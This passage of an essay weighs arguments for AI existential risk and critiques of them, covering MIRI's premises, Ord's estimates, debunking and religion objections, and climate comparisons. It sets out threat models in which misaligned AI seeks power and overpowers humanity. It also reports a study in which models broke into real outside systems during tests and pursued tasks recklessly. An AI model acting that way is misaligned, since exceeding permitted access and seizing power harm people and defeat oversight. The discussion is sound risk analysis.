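1. AI systems will come to surpass people at the things that let people run the world, such as science, planning and persuasion.
2. The people who build these systems will not be able to make sure that the systems' goals match ours.
3. Systems with the wrong goals will try to gain power over us, because power helps with almost any goal, and they will succeed.
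4. We will never recover, either because we are dead or because we have lost control of our future for good.

On the first premise, MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at a human level. It expects weak systems to be better than us at some things and worse at others, and strong ones to be far beyond the human range. On the second, *The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, accepts that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, but argues that most of the goals it could have would be very bad for us, so our ignorance doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. Similarly, if you tip a load of bricks off a lorry, you can't predict where each will land, but you can be fairly sure that they won't form a house.

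The third premise does not require malice. According to Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined in 2000 a machine that is told to solve a famous mathematical problem and converts the whole solar system, including people, into computing equipment to solve it. Philosophers have since made the reasoning more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini say that advanced systems are likely to seek power "under certain assumptions". Much of the disagreement is over whether those assumptions hold.

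The fourth premise separates machines from most other disasters. People on remote islands might survive a nuclear war or a plague, but they would be less safe from an opponent that could search for them.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He based the AI estimate on what he took to be the overall view of experts in 2020, that machines had about an even chance of outdoing people at almost every task within the century. Those two AI figures imply a risk of roughly 1 in 5 if such machines arrive.

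Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes their central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, thinks they explain well how current models work and how little anyone understands of the models' reasoning. But he complains that they don't explain why every safeguard would fail, which he considers the essential part. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds the case incomplete. Better evidence about machines could answer or confirm these objections to the second and third premises.

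### An argument about the believers

A debunking argument leaves the machines alone and goes after the people who are afraid of them. It tries to show that a belief deserves less trust because its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. Applied to AI, it runs like this:

1. People have always expected the end of the world, and they have always been wrong.
2. The expectation has psychological causes, such as the fear of death, that would produce it whether or not the end was near.
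3. So the fact that people now expect machines to end the world is weak evidence that machines will.

For the first step, Just Tech cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse, usually made on religious grounds. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds technological dooms, from bombing and radioactive fallout to overpopulation and now AI, and says that demand for them far exceeds supply.

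But Palladium's history doesn't support "always". According to it, there was no popular fear of technology destroying civilization during the Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin, watching early balloons, hoped that air power might convince kings of the folly of war. Victorian intellectuals worried that the coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear became widespread only after the First World War, which fits MacLeod's view that each fear of doom needs a social explanation.

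One of Palladium's examples of a failed prediction was also partly right. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Civilization survived, but bombers did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo. Anyone who had dismissed Baldwin as one more prophet of doom would have badly underestimated the danger of air raids.

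Scott Alexander replies more generally on his blog Astral Codex Ten. For every panic that came to nothing, he can name a danger that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco or lead in petrol. If we have a bias towards alarm, we may also have one towards ignoring danger. To use the record of false alarms against fears of AI, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected warnings, and Alexander doubts that anybody has done so. For extinction, the record also has the survivorship bias that MacLeod mentioned.

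Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it only returns you to the estimate you had before you heard people raise the alarm. Suppose you give machines a 5% chance of ending human history, and you think people would raise the alarm 90% of the time whether the danger was real or not. Hearing the alarm then leaves your estimate at 5%. If you think people would raise it 90% of the time for a real danger and 60% of the time for an imaginary one, your estimate rises to about 7%. In neither case does the alarm give you a reason to go below 5%.

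This weakens appeals to dread, and Yudkowsky and Soares make plenty of them. Ball noticed that the sceptics in their parables tend to scoff at a wiser, more worried character shortly before dying horribly. Being frightened by those scenes teaches a reader nothing about AI. The debunking argument may also count against Ord's number, because he deliberately began with overall impressions and then adjusted for the evidence, rather than starting near zero and waiting for proof. If films or a fear of death helped to form the experts' impressions, his 1 in 10 is less trustworthy. But the debunking argument doesn't affect the strength of the four premises, which only evidence about machines can change.

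In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. It found that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not hidden anything or adopted goals of their own. These findings are evidence about the second and third premises, but they do not change what *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* mean.

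### Calling it a religion

Other people have dismissed the danger from AI as disguised religion, though no reviewer reports Roberts doing so. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought it a mistake even to call the disagreement a debate. Lanier said that it was "really about religion, people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition", and that one doesn't like to criticize other people's religions. Treating the fear as a religion lets him avoid discussing whether the believers are right.

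Lanier had made a more interesting argument about money a year earlier, in *The Myth Of AI*. Translators produce the text from which translation software learns, but the AI gets the credit and whoever owns the computers gets the profits. He compares this with telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when it is really for an elite. He may well be right about this, but the machines could still be dangerous.

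Poole (2025) writes in the Spectator that AI doomerism is probably "just another millennarian apocalypse cult". His article, *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, reviews Tom Ough's book about people who work to prevent catastrophes. Ball, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares for the same magazine two months later, doesn't call them religious. Poole's objection about the machines themselves, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or how one would behave, supports his case better than the word "cult" does.

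Roberts is less convincing when he says that asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar storms are much more dangerous. He groups together anything that could cause extinction "or at least a very bad few decades for billions of people", though these are very different outcomes. Ord put the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit Earth this century at less than 1 in 150 million.

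Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, similarly combines two arguments. He imagines someone lecturing bioethicists on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how to clone one. This is a fair challenge, and defenders of the first premise should answer it. He then says that people in certain circles take superintelligence as "an article of faith", and traces the belief to technology subcultures that formed in the early 2000s. This history may explain who came to hold the belief, but the challenge doesn't depend on it.

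Scholars of religion have made a more careful case. The journal *Zygon* published four papers from a 2018 meeting on AI and the apocalypse in Bedford, England. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe a movement Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI. Its leading figures, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, feel trapped in slow, mortal bodies. They expect to escape by moving their minds into machines, which they think will then spread intelligence across the universe. Geraci finds the same structure in Jewish and Christian apocalypses, where the faithful leave a corrupt world for a perfect one in new, purified bodies.

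The close parallel is with the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil, who promise a new Jerusalem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die and nothing good to follow. Beth Singler, one of the symposium's contributors, argues that anxiety lies at the root of both AI hopes and AI fears. She may be right, but if the same anxiety can lead one person to Kurzweil's view and another to Yudkowsky's, it does not explain why either person holds the view they do.

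Watkins (2025) runs into this problem in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman essay whose way of reading is very close to Roberts's. Watkins thinks science fiction criticizes the present and doesn't predict the future, and he treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as science fiction. He borrows from the critic Frank Kermode the idea that apocalypses give history a beginning, middle and end like those of a life. Yudkowsky's younger brother died in 2004, aged 19. Watkins was moved by what Yudkowsky wrote about the loss, and concludes that Yudkowsky's real subject has always been death. He adds that he can't say whether AI will kill us all.

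He is right to keep that question open. But by his own account, Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who hoped that superhuman AI would let people live for ever. He then saw that it might go wrong, and only later decided that it would kill us. His hatred of death was there all along, so it cannot explain the change. If anything, it gave him a reason to keep believing that the machines would be safe. The same goes for Bostrom, since his friend Daniel Hill told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of wanting to live for ever. This doesn't show that the two men are right, but it makes their worry about AI hard to attribute to wishful thinking.

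The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* goes to the opposite extreme from Watkins. Its reviewer admits being tempted to reflect on the book's authors and the cultural moment, but decides that only truth matters when a book's message is that we are all about to die. That rule is sound for anyone deciding what to do about AI, but it is too strict in general, because a false belief can be worth explaining.

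### Apocalypse and extinction

In *X-Risk*, Moynihan responds to the religious reading as a historian, denying that existential risk is a secular version of an old prophecy. He argues that the destruction in an apocalypse has a moral, and that something of value survives it, whether in the gods, an afterlife or a new creation. Extinction, by contrast, has no moral, and the universe continues with nobody in it to care.

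Moynihan thinks people could not have had this idea until a few centuries ago. Plato described cataclysms that wiped out earlier peoples, but as part of an endless cycle. Lucretius thought our world would perish but that what was lost would eventually return. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would be gone for ever. But even in 1796 the astronomer Laplace, who had realized that the small risk of a comet hitting the Earth adds up over time, remained confident that civilization would arise again. Moynihan's first proper example in fiction is Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills humanity and the rest of nature survives.

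This challenges Roberts's account of Ragnarök. If Moynihan is right, the Norse storytellers had no concept of a lifeless universe to fear, and they brought the world back because they assumed that worlds come back. The bleak exceptions that Jacobs named fit Moynihan's dates, since Byron wrote "Darkness" in 1816 and Wells published *The Time Machine* in 1895. "Could not" is probably too strong, because anybody who has seen an empty village can imagine an empty world. The Norse also knew that each of them would die, so Moynihan's argument doesn't undermine Roberts's wider thesis about mortality.

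Moynihan's history also weakens the debunking argument. People came to believe in extinction partly because they found the bones of extinct animals and calculated the orbits of comets, and these causes bear heavily on whether the belief is true. The fear of AI began with less evidence. When the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine might improve itself until it far surpassed us, he had an argument but no such machine to observe.

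The main difference between the stories and the danger is what happens afterwards. The nuclear war in *The Terminator* is horrific but not an existential catastrophe, because people survive it and win. A catastrophe can be existential even if people survive. If Neo had never woken up, *The Matrix* would be about one, because most of humanity would still be alive but nobody would ever get out. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI called Sable kills everyone with an engineered disease, and there is no resistance movement or reset ending.

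The novelist Alan Glynn gives some reason to think that reset endings could make people underrate the danger. In Literary Hub's *The Apocalypse We Can't Even See*, he observes that in stories about AI, from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*, something essential in us always survives, and the machines either resemble us or want to. Bostrom's superintelligence might be as indifferent to us as we are to ants. Audiences who have learned from films to expect a fight may not be looking for a danger that doesn't involve one.

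Glynn also thinks that AI causes far less fear and outrage than nuclear weapons did, but he doesn't show that films are to blame. Films could just as easily increase fear, since a vivid disaster is easy to remember and may therefore seem more likely. Fiction has also given sceptics a vocabulary. Khatchadourian reports that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". To find out how films affect people's judgment of the danger, somebody would have to ask for their estimates before and after they watched films with different endings.

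### The climate chapter as a test

Roberts's treatment of climate change shows that a critic can explain the stories about a danger and still believe in the danger. Most of the book is fairly light-hearted, but the Goodreads reviewer Tom Stanger found the climate chapter very serious, and another, tomi green, thought it became a little activist. On NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers advance copies, one reader found in the book a persuasive argument for taking part in measures against climate change. That reader also understood Roberts to say that apocalyptic thinking leads us to ignore talk of climate doom, and almost to enjoy it. So Roberts apparently thinks a taste for apocalypse can make people complacent, at least about the climate. He treats the warming as real and as something people can still act on.

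In this chapter Roberts uses psychology to explain why people are not frightened enough. The idea that human brains cannot handle long-term problems, which Simon B complained about, comes from the writer George Marshall. If psychological causes count against people who fear a danger, as a debunking argument assumes, they count equally against people who ignore one.

Simon B also objects that Roberts keeps saying "we", as if rich and poor were equally responsible, and thinks governments do little because powerful people are protecting investments worth trillions of dollars. Tomi green also wanted Roberts to look for deeper causes in economics, or in the habit of putting human beings at the centre of everything. They have a good case. People everywhere have much the same brains, but some countries have cut their emissions far more than others, so brains can't be the whole explanation. Marshall's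 idea may still help explain why voters put so little pressure on the people Simon B blames.

Money complicates the argument over AI too. Khatchadourian noticed in 2015 that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. A critic could explain away their calm as easily as Lanier explained away other people's alarm, but neither explanation would show whether a superintelligence would do what we wanted.

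The comparison with climate is limited in two ways. A danger can be real and avoidable without threatening to end humanity, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change reflects that. Roberts could also rely on climate scientists, who had been measuring the warming for decades, to establish the danger while he interpreted the stories. In 2020 nobody had comparable measurements of what a machine cleverer than us would do.
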